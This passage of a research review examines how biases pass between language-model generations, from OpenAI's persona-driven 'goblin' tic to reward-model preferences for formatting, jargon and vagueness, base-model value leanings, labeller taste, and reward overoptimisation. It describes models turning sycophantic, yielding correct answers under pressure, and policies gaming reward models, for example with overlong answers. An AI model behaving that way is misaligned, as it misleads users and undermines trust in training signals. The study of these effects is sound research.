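OpenAI measured the rise in the two words, the Nerdy personality's share of them, the scores the Nerdy reward gave, and the parallel increase with and without the Nerdy prompt. To explain these measurements, it inferred that training rewarded a playful style, some of the rewarded answers happened to contain a tic, and the model then produced the tic more often. It also inferred that some of the model's outputs went into supervised fine-tuning data, and that training on them made the tic more frequent still. OpenAI wrote that the evidence "suggests" transfer from Nerdy training, but The Decoder reported the feedback loop as a fact.

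The loop is plausible, and it is hard to think of a simpler account of GPT-5.5, but the measurements don't rule out other explanations. The Nerdy prompt asks for playful language, so some of the concentration in Nerdy conversations would probably have appeared even without a creature bonus in training. The reward audit has a similar weakness, because answers with goblins may be more playful throughout than answers without them. If so, the signal could have been rewarding playfulness in general, as OpenAI intended. Scoring the same answer with and without the goblin would distinguish these possibilities.

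The biggest gap concerns the cause of GPT-5.5's extra goblins. They could have come from the recycled answers in its fine-tuning data, from the Nerdy reward if that was still part of its training, or from both. OpenAI doesn't say how long the reward remained in use for GPT-5.5, what share of the fine-tuning examples contained creature words, or which of those examples earlier models had written. It published no experiment that removed one cause at a time. Such an experiment would need about four training runs: one with both the reward and the unfiltered data, one with each alone, and one with neither. A smaller model would probably be enough. OpenAI instead removed both, which was a sensible way to get rid of the goblins, but a goblin-free successor won't show which of the two mattered.

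The case is also only partly about reward models. OpenAI attributes the problem to a "reward signal" but does not say whether it came from a model trained on preference pairs or an AI judge with written instructions. Mother Jones described high rankings from human evaluators, which OpenAI does not mention in its post. The evidence that recycled outputs carry biases forward is somewhat better, since the creature words were in the next model's data.

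The timing seems most likely to generalise. OpenAI noticed the symptom in November and had traced it to the Nerdy personality by about March. In between, it released further models and began training GPT-5.5. Developers that release models every few months will often start training the next one before they understand what is wrong with the current one, so any flaw that takes longer to explain than the gap between releases has at least one more chance to be passed on. Goblins were also easy to find by searching for the word, whereas flattery, which led OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o in 2025, has no such keyword.

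### When a habit leaves the persona that taught it

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) have since independently tested one part of OpenAI's account in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*. They had Qwen3-4B answer ordinary prompts as a nerdy mentor who must always bring up goblins, and kept the answers that did. They then fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, to imitate those answers under various system prompts, and counted goblin mentions both under the prompt used in training and under others.

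The training prompt affected how far the habit spread. When Llama was trained with the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", it mentioned goblins in 60.1% of answers under that prompt and 50.5% under the others. Training with a more distinctive persona could confine the habit almost completely to that persona. In one set of runs, the models mentioned goblins in 63.8% of answers under their training persona and 0.4% otherwise.

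Training under a persona did not confine the habit to that persona if the model already had it. Zhao and colleagues first trained a model on the goblin answers with no system prompt, which brought the rate of goblin mentions under other prompts to 46.4%. They then trained it on the same answers under a persona, and the rate under other prompts rose to 68.0%. Persona training alone had barely raised that rate. They explain that a model has a default persona which influences all its others, and that training which affects the default spreads widely.

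If the same thing happens in large models, a reward confined to one personality may do little harm outside it in the first generation, but much more in a later generation whose ordinary answers already contain the habit. OpenAI's history, with a modest rise at GPT-5.1 and a larger one at GPT-5.4, would fit this explanation, but it would fit others too. Goblin training under the default prompt also made a different habit less contained. When the researchers then trained sycophancy under a persona, the gap between its rate under that persona and its rate elsewhere shrank from 20.7 to 7.4 percentage points. Such effects of one habit on another varied a good deal.

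These experiments trained models by imitation, with a goblin in every training answer, whereas OpenAI's models learned from a reward that favoured creature words only some of the time. The experiments therefore support the general idea of spread between personas, but they are weak evidence of how strong it was in ChatGPT. Spread can also be avoided in principle. When Zhao and colleagues penalised changes to the model's answers under the default prompt, Qwen's rate of goblin mentions outside the training prompt fell from 39.4% to 4.5%, and its rate under the training prompt did not drop.

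### How little biased data it takes

The carry-forward view matters more because a reward model can pick up a bias from very little skewed data, as Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) found in *From Lists to Emojis*. They removed every sample containing bold text or lists from UltraFeedback, a dataset whose prompts the Allen Institute reused for several models. They then added a small number of pairs in which the two answers were identical except that the preferred one had the formatting. With each mixture, they trained a reward model based on Llama 3 8B Instruct.

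Researchers measured the bias by giving each reward model 200 pairs of answers that differed only in formatting. An unbiased model should score the formatted answer higher about half the time.

| Biased pairs added, as a share of the data | Formatted answer wins: bold | Formatted answer wins: lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
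| 1.40% | not reported | 79.5% |

The UltraFeedback pairs numbered at most 71,600, so 0.7% is about 500 pairs or fewer. A developer that pools old labels with new ones, as Meta did for Llama 2, could easily have that many skewed pairs left over from an early batch without anyone noticing. However, the added pairs differed only in formatting, so nothing else could explain the labels. In ordinary data, formatted answers also differ from plain ones in content, so each pair should bias the reward model less.

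Zhang and colleagues also tested reward models released by other developers, in which nobody had deliberately planted a bias. One of these, FsfairX, was trained on a public collection of 700,000 preference pairs that combines Anthropic's HH-RLHF, HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and others. In that collection, 2.40% of the preferred answers used bold text, compared with 1.74% of the rejected ones, but FsfairX scored the bold version higher in 95.5% of the test pairs. It scored answers with emojis and exclamation marks lower than those without, and both were slightly rarer among the preferred answers. Christian and colleagues found that reward models also inherit biases from the language models they are built on, so the data may not fully explain these scores.

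The match between data and model was weaker for Zephyr, which was trained with DPO on a version of UltraFeedback. It chose exclamation marks in 72% of the test pairs. Zhang and colleagues regard this as consistent with its data, but by their own count exclamation marks were slightly more common in the rejected answers (24.0%) than in the preferred ones (22.5%). Counting features in a preference dataset is evidently a rough guide to what a model will learn from it.

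FsfairX and its successor, OffsetBias-RM, are a small example of inheritance through reward-model weights. Another team made OffsetBias-RM by training FsfairX further on data meant to remove several biases, though not formatting biases. The successor still favoured bold text, but in 77.5% of pairs instead of 95.5%. Its preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%, and a mild preference for an affirmative tone became a preference against it. A developer who knew FsfairX's biases would have known which features to test, but not whether each bias would grow, shrink or reverse.

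Zhang and colleagues tested whether the biases reached the policy by having their reward models rank five answers per prompt from Llama 3 8B Instruct, then running DPO on the highest- and lowest-ranked answers. The starting model already used a lot of bold text and lists. All four trained versions used more of both, including the one whose reward model was trained on data without such formatting.

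Their next experiment is the closest here to the compounding example. They started with a model that used less formatting, split 60,000 prompts into three batches, and trained on one batch after another. In each round, the same reward model scored fresh answers from the latest policy, and the penalty measured distance from that policy instead of the original one. After the first round, with only 20,000 prompts, the model used about as much formatting as one trained on all 60,000 in a single pass, and its formatting kept increasing in later rounds. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm in which the reward model also scores the policy's new answers during training, likewise produced more formatting than the single pass. These rounds of training on one small model still differ greatly from successive releases, where the base model, the data and the reward model may all change at once.

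The biases could be added deliberately or come from an earlier model. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) found that preference data gathered from a biased model increased the same bias in models that had lacked it.

Removing the formatting bias from the data was harder than introducing it. Zhang and colleagues deleted every pair with bold text or lists, which removed 57% of their data, and the resulting reward model did worse on RewardBench, a test of how well reward models pick the better answer. Giving the reward model a separate output to capture the effect of formatting worked better. The win rate for bold text fell from 89.0% to 50.5%, and for lists from 92.5% to 53.0%, with little or no loss on RewardBench. But this method requires a count of the unwanted feature, so it works only for biases already identified.

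### Four reward models from one dataset

Formatting is a fairly harmless bias and is easy to count. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied five features, some harder to spot: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They tested four reward models, two built on Google's Gemma 2 and two on Llama 3. All four were trained on the same Skywork reward data, a public collection of several older preference datasets.

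For each feature, the researchers had GPT-4o answer 100 questions, then rewrite each answer to exaggerate the feature. They then had it rewrite each exaggerated answer to undo the exaggeration, so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both rewritten versions. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with the answer that the reward model scored higher.

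Averaged over all five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed more than half the time. They scored the structured answer higher in 89.5% of pairs, but people also liked the structured answers, so the disagreement rate for structure was only about 15%. A strong preference in a reward model is therefore not enough to show a reward-model bias, because the people whose preferences it is meant to predict may share it.

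Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for the source of these preferences in a sample of 2,500 training pairs. When only one of the two answers had a list, labellers had picked it 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%, a slight preference compared with the reward models' much stronger one. Across the five features, when people saw the exaggerated features in isolation in the test pairs, they on average mildly disliked them (a correlation of −0.12 between a feature's presence and their choices), while the reward model favoured them (+0.36).

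The carry-forward view needs this kind of amplification, in which a dataset holds a lean too slight for anyone to worry about and each reward model that learns from it can turn that lean into a marked preference. But all four models used the Skywork data, and the researchers tested no comparison group of reward models with different training data. Their main results also average over the four models. These results would look much the same if any reward model built on any language model would favor jargon, whatever its training data.

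Their attempt at correction partly fills the gap, because it changed the data but not the base models. They looked for training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, had GPT-4o add the feature to the rejected answer, and labelled the originally preferred answer as better. After further training on these counterexamples, the reward models disagreed with people in 32.5% of pairs, down from 39.4%. The average difference between how often models and people chose the exaggerated answer fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but by only 3.4 for length. Scores on RewardBench barely changed. So the reward models' preferences respond to the data, at least for vagueness and jargon, which makes it more plausible that the data helped create them.

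For the other two features, the correction slightly increased disagreement, from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. Before the correction, the reward models favoured lists no more than people did and favoured sycophantic answers less, so training them to penalise these features moved them further from human judgement. Fein and colleagues found the same kind of overcorrection for length in newer reward models. A developer that reuses a dataset along with someone else's correction for it may inherit two opposing biases.

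The researchers also gave the same pairs to three AI judges: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These judges chose the sycophantic answer in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people. If that holds outside this test, a developer that replaced its old reward model with one of these judges would make flattery worse. The test was limited to single-turn questions in English with artificially exaggerated answers, and sycophancy often develops over a longer conversation. The researchers also did not train a policy with these reward models, so the evidence that such preferences reach finished models has to come from other work, like that of Zhang and colleagues.

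### Which questions a model gives way on

Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed 30 open models through their whole training by testing 741 checkpoints, or saved stages. They gave each checkpoint 240 short moral scenarios, each with a verdict, such as "wrong", that it had supposedly already reached. The user then disagreed or asked "Are you sure?", and the researchers measured how much more often the model abandoned the verdict than it did after a neutral remark. This gave them both an average and a record of the questions on which each model gave way.

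The pattern of questions on which a model gave way under pressure formed mostly during fine-tuning and preference training. For Tülu 3 8B, the researchers tried to predict the released model's pattern from other checkpoints, after allowing for how each one answered without pressure. Using the model's own checkpoint after preference training removed 85% of the remaining prediction error, while using a model post-trained differently from the same base removed 19%. For the 70B version, predictions from the model's own earlier stage identified the questions on which it gave way most with a precision of 0.90, compared with 0.50 for predictions from the differently trained model.

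This gives the carry-forward view fairly indirect support. If a model's particular weak spots come from its fine-tuning and preference data, reusing those data could plausibly reproduce them. But a checkpoint after preference training is already close to the released model, so it should predict that model well, and Huang and Cai did not test whether the same preference data would produce the same weak spots on a new base model.

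Huang and Cai's results for the average level of yielding fit the view less well. Most of the 30 models already tended to give way before post-training, which then moved the tendency up or down, with a median change of 0.11 on a scale where 0.5 would mean that pressure added 50 percentage points to the rate of abandoned verdicts. In Olmo 3 7B, the measure rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 steps of a late stage of pretraining, when the Allen Institute introduced data containing instructions. If earlier chat models wrote some of that data, their recycled outputs could have passed on a bias through pretraining, but Huang and Cai did not trace who wrote it. In K2-Horizon, another open model, the tendency was already present at the first checkpoint they could measure, long before any preference data could have taught it.

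## The view that biases come from the pretrained model or the labellers

A bias can also recur without any reuse if the pretrained model already has it or if it reflects labellers' preferences. Sycophancy in K2-Horizon seems to have come from the pretrained model. The evidence about pretrained models is better controlled than the evidence about labellers, and much of it comes from work on reward models, which inherit biases from the language models they are built from.

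### Scoring every possible one-word answer

In 2025 Christian and colleagues introduced exhaustive token search, a way to look for such leanings. They put a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" to a reward model and have it score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. The resulting ranking covers the whole vocabulary, so it doesn't depend on which answers the researchers sampled. Among ten leading public reward models, the choice of base model explained 27% of the variance in how differently the models ranked tokens.

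Their 2026 study looked at what those differences were. It covered ten reward models from the RewardBench leaderboard, six built on Llama 3 models and four on Gemma 2, with 2 to 27 billion parameters. The researchers used psychologists' lists of words for two broad kinds of value. Agency words concern individual goals ("success", "skills"), and communion words concern relationships ("love", "friends"). Each reward model scored 263 of these words as answers to 54 questions, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst.

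When the question asked for the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing, as one would expect if the scores reflect something like a value and not just a word's familiarity. The differences had a Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43, meaning the two groups' averages were about 0.4 standard deviations apart. If the rankings were normally distributed, a random pick from the higher group would rank above a random pick from the lower one about 61% of the time.

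The difference between the Gemma-based and Llama-based models is one of degree. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens included five communion words and no agency words for a Gemma-based model, and 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for a Llama-based model. The Llama-based models therefore also gave high scores to communion words such as "love".

A second word list, covering moral themes, gave less clear results. Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher as answers to "best" questions, while Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. But for authority, loyalty and sanctity, whichever group ranked the words higher for "best" also ranked them higher for "worst". Those results probably reflect a general tendency to rank those words highly, and they are weaker evidence of a difference in values than the agency and communion results.

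### Tracing the difference to pretraining

A reward model could have picked up these leanings from its preference data, so Christian and colleagues looked for them in the underlying language models. They compared the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to 82 nouns from the agency and communion lists. The same pattern appeared in both the instruction-tuned and pretrained models. The pretrained models had no preference training, so the difference can't have begun with preference data.

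The researchers also compared the models without a word list, by inverting the formula for reward training. This gives the reward that would turn one model into the other, which is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, up to a constant and a scale factor.

This ratio goes wrong for tokens that neither model would ever produce. If one model gives a nonsense token a probability of one in a trillion and the other gives it one in a billion, the ratio is 1,000, which looks like a huge difference. The researchers therefore weighted each token by its average probability under the two models:

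$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q - \log p)$$

Here p is Gemma's probability for the token and q is Llama's. The nonsense token now scores about 0.000000003, while a token with a probability of 5% under Gemma and 50% under Llama scores 0.63. To check the measure, the researchers trained a copy of Gemma to answer with one of ten authority words, such as "obedience". The measure ranked those words as its top ten tokens when the prompt format matched the one in training.

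In the comparison of the two small models on the "greatest thing ever" question, "Freedom" ranked first of 85,517 tokens and "Love" ranked second to last, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 chat models, and the gap generally grew with model size. A company that built several products on Llama 3 would therefore probably find this leaning in all of them, even if it collected completely new feedback for each.

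### How much preference data it takes

The public reward models differed in their data and training methods as well as their base models. Christian and colleagues therefore trained their own from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and Gemma 2 2B IT, with identical data and settings. One set used about 77,000 preference pairs from Skywork, and the others used between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from Unified Feedback. The researchers saved the models trained on Skywork data every 1,000 steps and ran the token search on each saved version.

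The gap between the two Skywork models was widest at the start. It narrowed over the first four checkpoints as the models moved towards each other, then settled about a third of the way through training and never closed. The Gemma-based model raised its scores for words like "choice" and lowered them for "neighbors" and "volunteers", while the Llama-based model raised its scores for "families" and lowered them for "accuracy".

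The source of the data made little difference, but it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more to narrow the gap between the Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models. Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based ones. Their leaning didn't shrink during training on the Skywork data and may have grown, and after 106,000 pairs they still differed from both other groups.

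The researchers also tested the Generalizable Reward Models (GRMs), which another team had built on Llama and Gemma and trained on more than 630,000 pairs. A large gap remained between the Llama and Gemma versions. GRM training is designed to preserve the language model's ability to generate text. This may also preserve the model's leanings, but the study did not test that separately.

It is hard to judge how much this matters for commercial models. Meta trained its Llama 2 reward models on 2.9 million comparisons, far more than the 100,000 that helped here. But the 100,000 figure comes from models of 2 and 3 billion parameters, and the language models' leanings grew with size. The researchers also used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original weights unchanged, and this could limit how much new data can change a model. Agency versus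 communion is also only one contrast among many, and 100,000 pairs might not be enough to close the gap on others.

One-word answers are a further limitation, because reward models learn from full conversations. Scores can also change with the prompt template. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports that five reward models scored between 0.417 and 0.585 on a test of moral comparisons under one template, and between 0.693 and 0.787 under another. Christian and colleagues reduce this risk by asking their question in 54 ways and comparing all the models on the same prompts. In their 2025 work they also searched for high-scoring answers of up to nine tokens and saw similar patterns. Those answers are still much shorter than a paragraph of advice, and the researchers didn't train a policy on any of these reward models, so we don't know how much of the difference would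 reach a finished assistant.

### Swapping the fine-tuning data

The same question arises for the fine-tuning that comes before reward training. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, studied it with 32 cognitive biases, such as the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion sounds believable. They took two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and Google's T5-11B, and the instruction dataset originally used with each. They trained each model on both datasets, with three random seeds per combination, and checked whether the resulting models were more alike in their biases when they shared a pretrained model or a dataset.

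Models built from the same pretrained model resembled each other more than models that shared a dataset. On a clustering measure where 1 means perfectly separate groups and 0 means no separation, grouping by pretrained model scored 0.104, grouping by dataset 0.028 and random grouping 0.014. The result held for versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that outside developers had fine-tuned. Still, 0.104 is low, and the groups overlapped a lot.

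The biases were mostly undetectable in the pretrained models. On the believable-conclusion test, where zero means no bias, pretrained T5 scored −0.03 and pretrained OLMo 0.04. After their original fine-tuning, they scored 0.50 and −0.32. When Itzhak and colleagues swapped the fine-tuning datasets, most T5-based models still scored positive and most OLMo-based models still scored negative. A developer who tested only the pretrained model would have found little bias, then seen it appear during fine-tuning and reasonably blamed the new data.

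Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, extended the comparison to preference training. They tested language models on situations that call for tact, such as when someone has baked a cake. The speaker privately gives the cake a star rating, and the language model picks what the speaker would say from eight options. They then used a psychological model of polite speech to estimate how much weight the choices give to truthfulness, the listener's feelings and the impression the speaker makes.

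The researchers trained eight versions, one for each combination of two starting models (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct), two preference datasets (UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF) and two algorithms (DPO and PPO). The largest shifts came in the first quarter of training. UltraFeedback moved both models towards telling the truth, and HH-RLHF moved them towards considering the listener's feelings, but neither dataset made the two models converge. Qwen ended with more weight on truth and less on the speaker's image than Llama, whichever dataset and algorithm they used.

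This resembles the reward-model result, where a gap shrank but did not close. But Murthy and colleagues started from instruction-tuned models, which had already been through Meta's or Alibaba's preference training. Some of what they attribute to the base model may come from that earlier feedback, which would support the carry-forward view.

### What labellers reward

The main evidence that biases come from labellers' taste is sycophancy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and found sycophancy in all of them. The assistants praised arguments more when the user claimed to like them, and often gave up correct answers when the user asked if they were sure. Since the models came from different companies, the researchers looked for the cause in training on human feedback, which all the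 companies used.

"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" (Sharma et al., 2023) used GPT-4 to describe 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's HH-RLHF data in terms of 23 features, such as whether an answer was truthful or agreed with the user's beliefs. It then fitted a statistical model to predict which answer the labeller had chosen. Agreement with the user was consistently among the most predictive features. Labellers also favoured truthful answers, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

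In a second experiment, the researchers collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote answers that either corrected the user or agreed convincingly. Claude 2's preference model (Anthropic's term for a reward model) scored the flattering answer above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the flattering answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the flattering answer higher 45% of the time. People also usually preferred the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They had no internet access, so some were probably persuaded by the flattering answer, and a company that hired new labellers under the same conditions would have the same problem.

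Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, which they took as a sign that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, as well as feedback, contributed.

The newest re-examination suggests that labellers' pull towards agreement is real but fairly weak. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to rate how far each answer in three human preference datasets validated the user, and compared the preferred answers with the rejected ones:

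| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (paid crowdworkers) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena (public votes) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Much of the gap came from cases where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. When the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment, whose annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable answer.

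Even a weak preference can matter after training. In HH-RLHF, the more agreeable answer won 59% of the time, excluding ties, which is equivalent to a bonus of about 0.35 points in the Bradley-Terry formula. With β at 2, that bonus would double the odds of the more agreeable answer. For Community Alignment, the same calculation gives an increase in the odds of about a fifth. Both figures probably overstate the harm, since some of the agreement was deserved.

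Differences between datasets also complicate the claim that labellers' tastes would bring a bias back. The pull towards agreement was similar among crowdworkers and public voters but nearly absent in Community Alignment, a project designed to capture diverse values. Bhattacharjee and colleagues think the setting mattered as well as the people, because a voter in Chatbot Arena picks a personal favourite, while a Community Alignment annotator may be thinking more explicitly about values. If they are right, a developer can't expect new labels alone to remove the bias, but it might get a different result by asking different people or changing how it asks them.

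AI judges also favour some kinds of answers over others, depending partly on their instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values that seemed likely to make a judge favour agreement, including supportiveness and social harmony, and wrote grading instructions that either emphasised or suppressed each one. They then trained Llama 3.2 3B against the judge's scores. After 1,000 steps, the models trained with the emphasised instructions agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than those trained with the suppressed ones. Instructions based on randomly chosen values had effects in both directions. Because the researchers deliberately looked for troublesome values, the result shows that a judge's instructions can pass on a bias but gives little evidence of how often they do. Instructions to be supportive also tend to stay in annotation guidelines for years, which makes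 it harder to separate new labels from reused material.

### Overused words

Labellers' tastes may also explain why models overuse some words. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) compared how the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B continued 9,853 scientific abstracts from 2020. The tuned model used "nuanced" 51.4 times per million words, and the pretrained model used it 0.6 times. Of the 814 words that the tuned model used significantly more than the pretrained model, 813 were also more common in its text than in the original abstracts.

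They then tested whether people like such words. They recruited 400 participants from countries in the Global South where English is widely used, because AI companies often hire labellers there, and showed them pairs of abstracts of similar length and content. One abstract in each pair had many of the overused words and the other had few. After excluding careless participants, they found that people preferred the abstract with more overused words in 52.4% of the 4,039 remaining ratings, a statistically significant difference.

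The raters' preference for the word-heavy abstracts is also very small, and arguably too small to explain the overuse by itself. A 52.4% win rate is worth about 0.1 points. In the ideal formula, β would have to be around 46 for a bonus of that size to make a word 84 times as common, as happened with "nuanced". The raters didn't seem to like that word either, since they chose the word-heavy abstract only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced". So something else must have contributed. Reward models can exaggerate slight leanings, as the work on jargon and vagueness found, and the tuned Llama had also learned from example answers during instruction tuning. Juzek and Ward consider instruction tuning an unlikely cause, but their comparison doesn't separate it from preference training.

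They also don't establish why raters would like these words. Young raters may be early adopters of a change already under way in the language, or people who skim unfamiliar text may treat certain words as signs of quality. In the first case, the overused words would change with each new group of labellers, whereas in the second the same words would recur for as long as the job involved skimming.

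There is even less evidence for this explanation of other habits. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) examines chatbots' tendency towards emphatic self-correction, which means denying one thing before asserting another. The paper calls human feedback "probably the decisive" source and also points to marketing copy in the pretraining data. It acknowledges that this is an inference, because its measurements compare chatbots with human writers and include no pretrained model.

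### When an old reward model keeps its own base model's leanings

The reward-model results can also support the view that reuse matters. If a reward model takes on the leanings of the language model it was built from, a developer that keeps the reward model also keeps those leanings, even after moving its assistant to a new pretrained model.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new pretrained model answers a question with a communion word eight times as often as with an agency word. The developer trains it with an old Llama-based reward model that scores the agency word one point higher. With β = 1, the odds fall from 8 to 1 to about 2.9 to 1, and with β = 2 the words become almost equally likely. The new assistant's answers would partly reflect the pretraining of a model the developer no longer uses. Inspecting the new pretrained model wouldn't reveal the cause, and collecting better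 preference data wouldn't help unless the developer also rebuilt the reward model.

Nobody appears to have tested this directly. Christian and colleagues tested the reward models but didn't train assistants with them. The closest thing to a test is an unintended one by Murthy and colleagues, who used the same reward model, ArmoRM, to train both the Qwen and the Llama policies in their PPO runs. ArmoRM is built on Llama 3 8B.

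The results are ambiguous. One measure in these runs describes the impression a speaker wants to give, from purely kind (0) to purely informative (1). With DPO, which uses no separate reward model, Qwen ended near 1 and Llama lower. With PPO, all four combinations of model and dataset ended near 0.7. This is consistent with ArmoRM having pulled Qwen towards Llama's leanings. But any shared reward model might pull two policies together, whatever model it was built on, and ArmoRM had learned from parts of the same two datasets. Qwen also kept its greater weight on telling the truth under PPO.

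A proper test would train the same policy twice, each time with a different reward model, where the two reward models differ only in the underlying language model. It would be cheap to run, because Christian and colleagues have published the reward models they trained from Llama and Gemma on identical data. If the policy trained with the Llama-based reward model used more agency words than the other, the reply would be right at least for small models.

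### An experiment to separate the sources

Pretrained models, reused feedback and labellers' tastes usually change together between releases, so comparing finished models can't separate their effects. An experiment could do so by starting from one reference run and changing one thing at a time. The reference run would use an older pretrained model for both the policy and the reward model, together with a preference dataset from a known group of labellers. The predictions would be:

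| Change from the reference run | If reused feedback causes the bias | If the pretrained model causes it | If labellers' taste causes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New pretrained model for both policy and reward model | Bias stays | Bias shifts to match the new model | Bias stays |
| New pretrained model for the policy only | Bias stays | Bias is a mixture of both models' leanings | Bias stays |
| Same labellers compare new answers | Bias falls | Bias stays | Bias returns |
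| Different labellers judge the old answers | Bias falls if it came from the old labels | Bias stays | Bias changes with the labellers |

Having the same people label new answers is the most informative way to tell whether a bias comes from reused data or from the labellers' taste. If the bias falls, it came from something particular to the old batch, such as a few hundred skewed pairs. If it comes back at the same strength, discarding the old data did not help. The developer would have to keep the annotation guidelines the same, because the effect of changed instructions could be mistaken for a change in taste. Swapping only the policy tests whether an old reward model carries its base model's values forward.

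Existing work covers part of this. Christian and colleagues changed the pretrained model while keeping the data fixed, but only for reward models, and the gap they found fits the pretraining column. Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared different groups of labellers, but those groups also judged different answers under different instructions. None of the studies above had the same people label a second batch and then trained a new model on it.

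The source probably varies from bias to bias. The preference for agency or communion words seems to come from pretraining, flattery depends at least partly on who labels the data, and OpenAI's creature words probably came from a reward signal and recycled answers. The experiment should therefore measure several biases in every run. It should also repeat each configuration with different random seeds, because Itzhak and colleagues found that a bias could be close to zero with one seed and much larger with another. Five configurations with three seeds each would take 15 training runs.

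Changing one choice at a time would miss interactions, which there is reason to expect because fine-tuning brought out opposite biases in T5 and OLMo. Testing every combination of the four choices (policy model, reward-model base, answers and labellers) would take 48 runs with three seeds per combination. That is affordable for small models, where human labels would be the main cost.

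## The view that renewal and correction break the line

Biases can also fade. Developers collect comparisons on their newest models' answers, retrain their reward models and try to fix known faults, as OpenAI did when it removed the reward signal behind the goblins. On this view, an error in one reward model should matter less with every generation. Experiments support this fairly well for a reward model's errors in predicting its labellers' choices. They give much less reason to think that new data and retraining remove the labellers' own biases, and targeted fixes have had mixed results.

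### Why an old reward model misjudges new answers

A reward model learns from answers that one or a few policies wrote. Training then moves the policy towards high-scoring answers, which look less and less like the ones the reward model learned from. Past some point, this leads to overoptimisation.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect at OpenAI. Human labels would have cost too much for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, which they called the gold model, to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimised a policy against each smaller model and tracked the scores the gold model gave the policy's answers.

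The gold score rose at first and later fell. To describe the curve, the researchers used the distance d, the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. Two simple formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \gamma d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \gamma \log d)$$

The constants α and γ depend on the method and on the reward model. Larger reward models had a smaller γ, so their scores stayed useful for longer. In the first formula the gain peaks at d = α/2γ and returns to zero at d = α/γ, so a developer who optimises to twice the best distance loses the whole gain. The researchers fitted this formula on best-of-N selection with N up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results for N up to 60,000.

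Gao and colleagues use answer length to illustrate how the fall happens. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may learn that longer is always better and keep rewarding length after extra words stop helping. They mention that in other experiments with the InstructGPT setup, they saw optimised policies write very long answers where a short one would have been preferable.

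This matters for successive generations because a new model's answers may differ from those the old reward model learned from, which would make the reward model's scores less reliable from the first step of reinforcement learning. The obvious remedy is to retrain it on fresh comparisons of the new model's own answers, like those Meta collected every week for Llama 2.

Gao and colleagues estimated how much this should help. Suppose a policy travels a total distance d in k rounds, with a fresh reward model for each round. If α and γ stay the same and the distances add up, each round contributes (d/k)(α − γ log(d/k)), and the total is:

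$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \gamma \log d + \gamma \log k)$$

Renewal therefore adds γd log k. The second round adds 0.69γd, the third 0.41γd and the fourth 0.29γd, so the early rounds help most. The α term, which includes the loss from random error in the scores, doesn't change. If a score equals true quality plus independent noise with half the variance of true quality, only two thirds of any gain in score is a gain in true quality, and on these assumptions extra rounds don't improve that fraction. The researchers did not test the formula over several rounds, and they expected it to fail for very large k.

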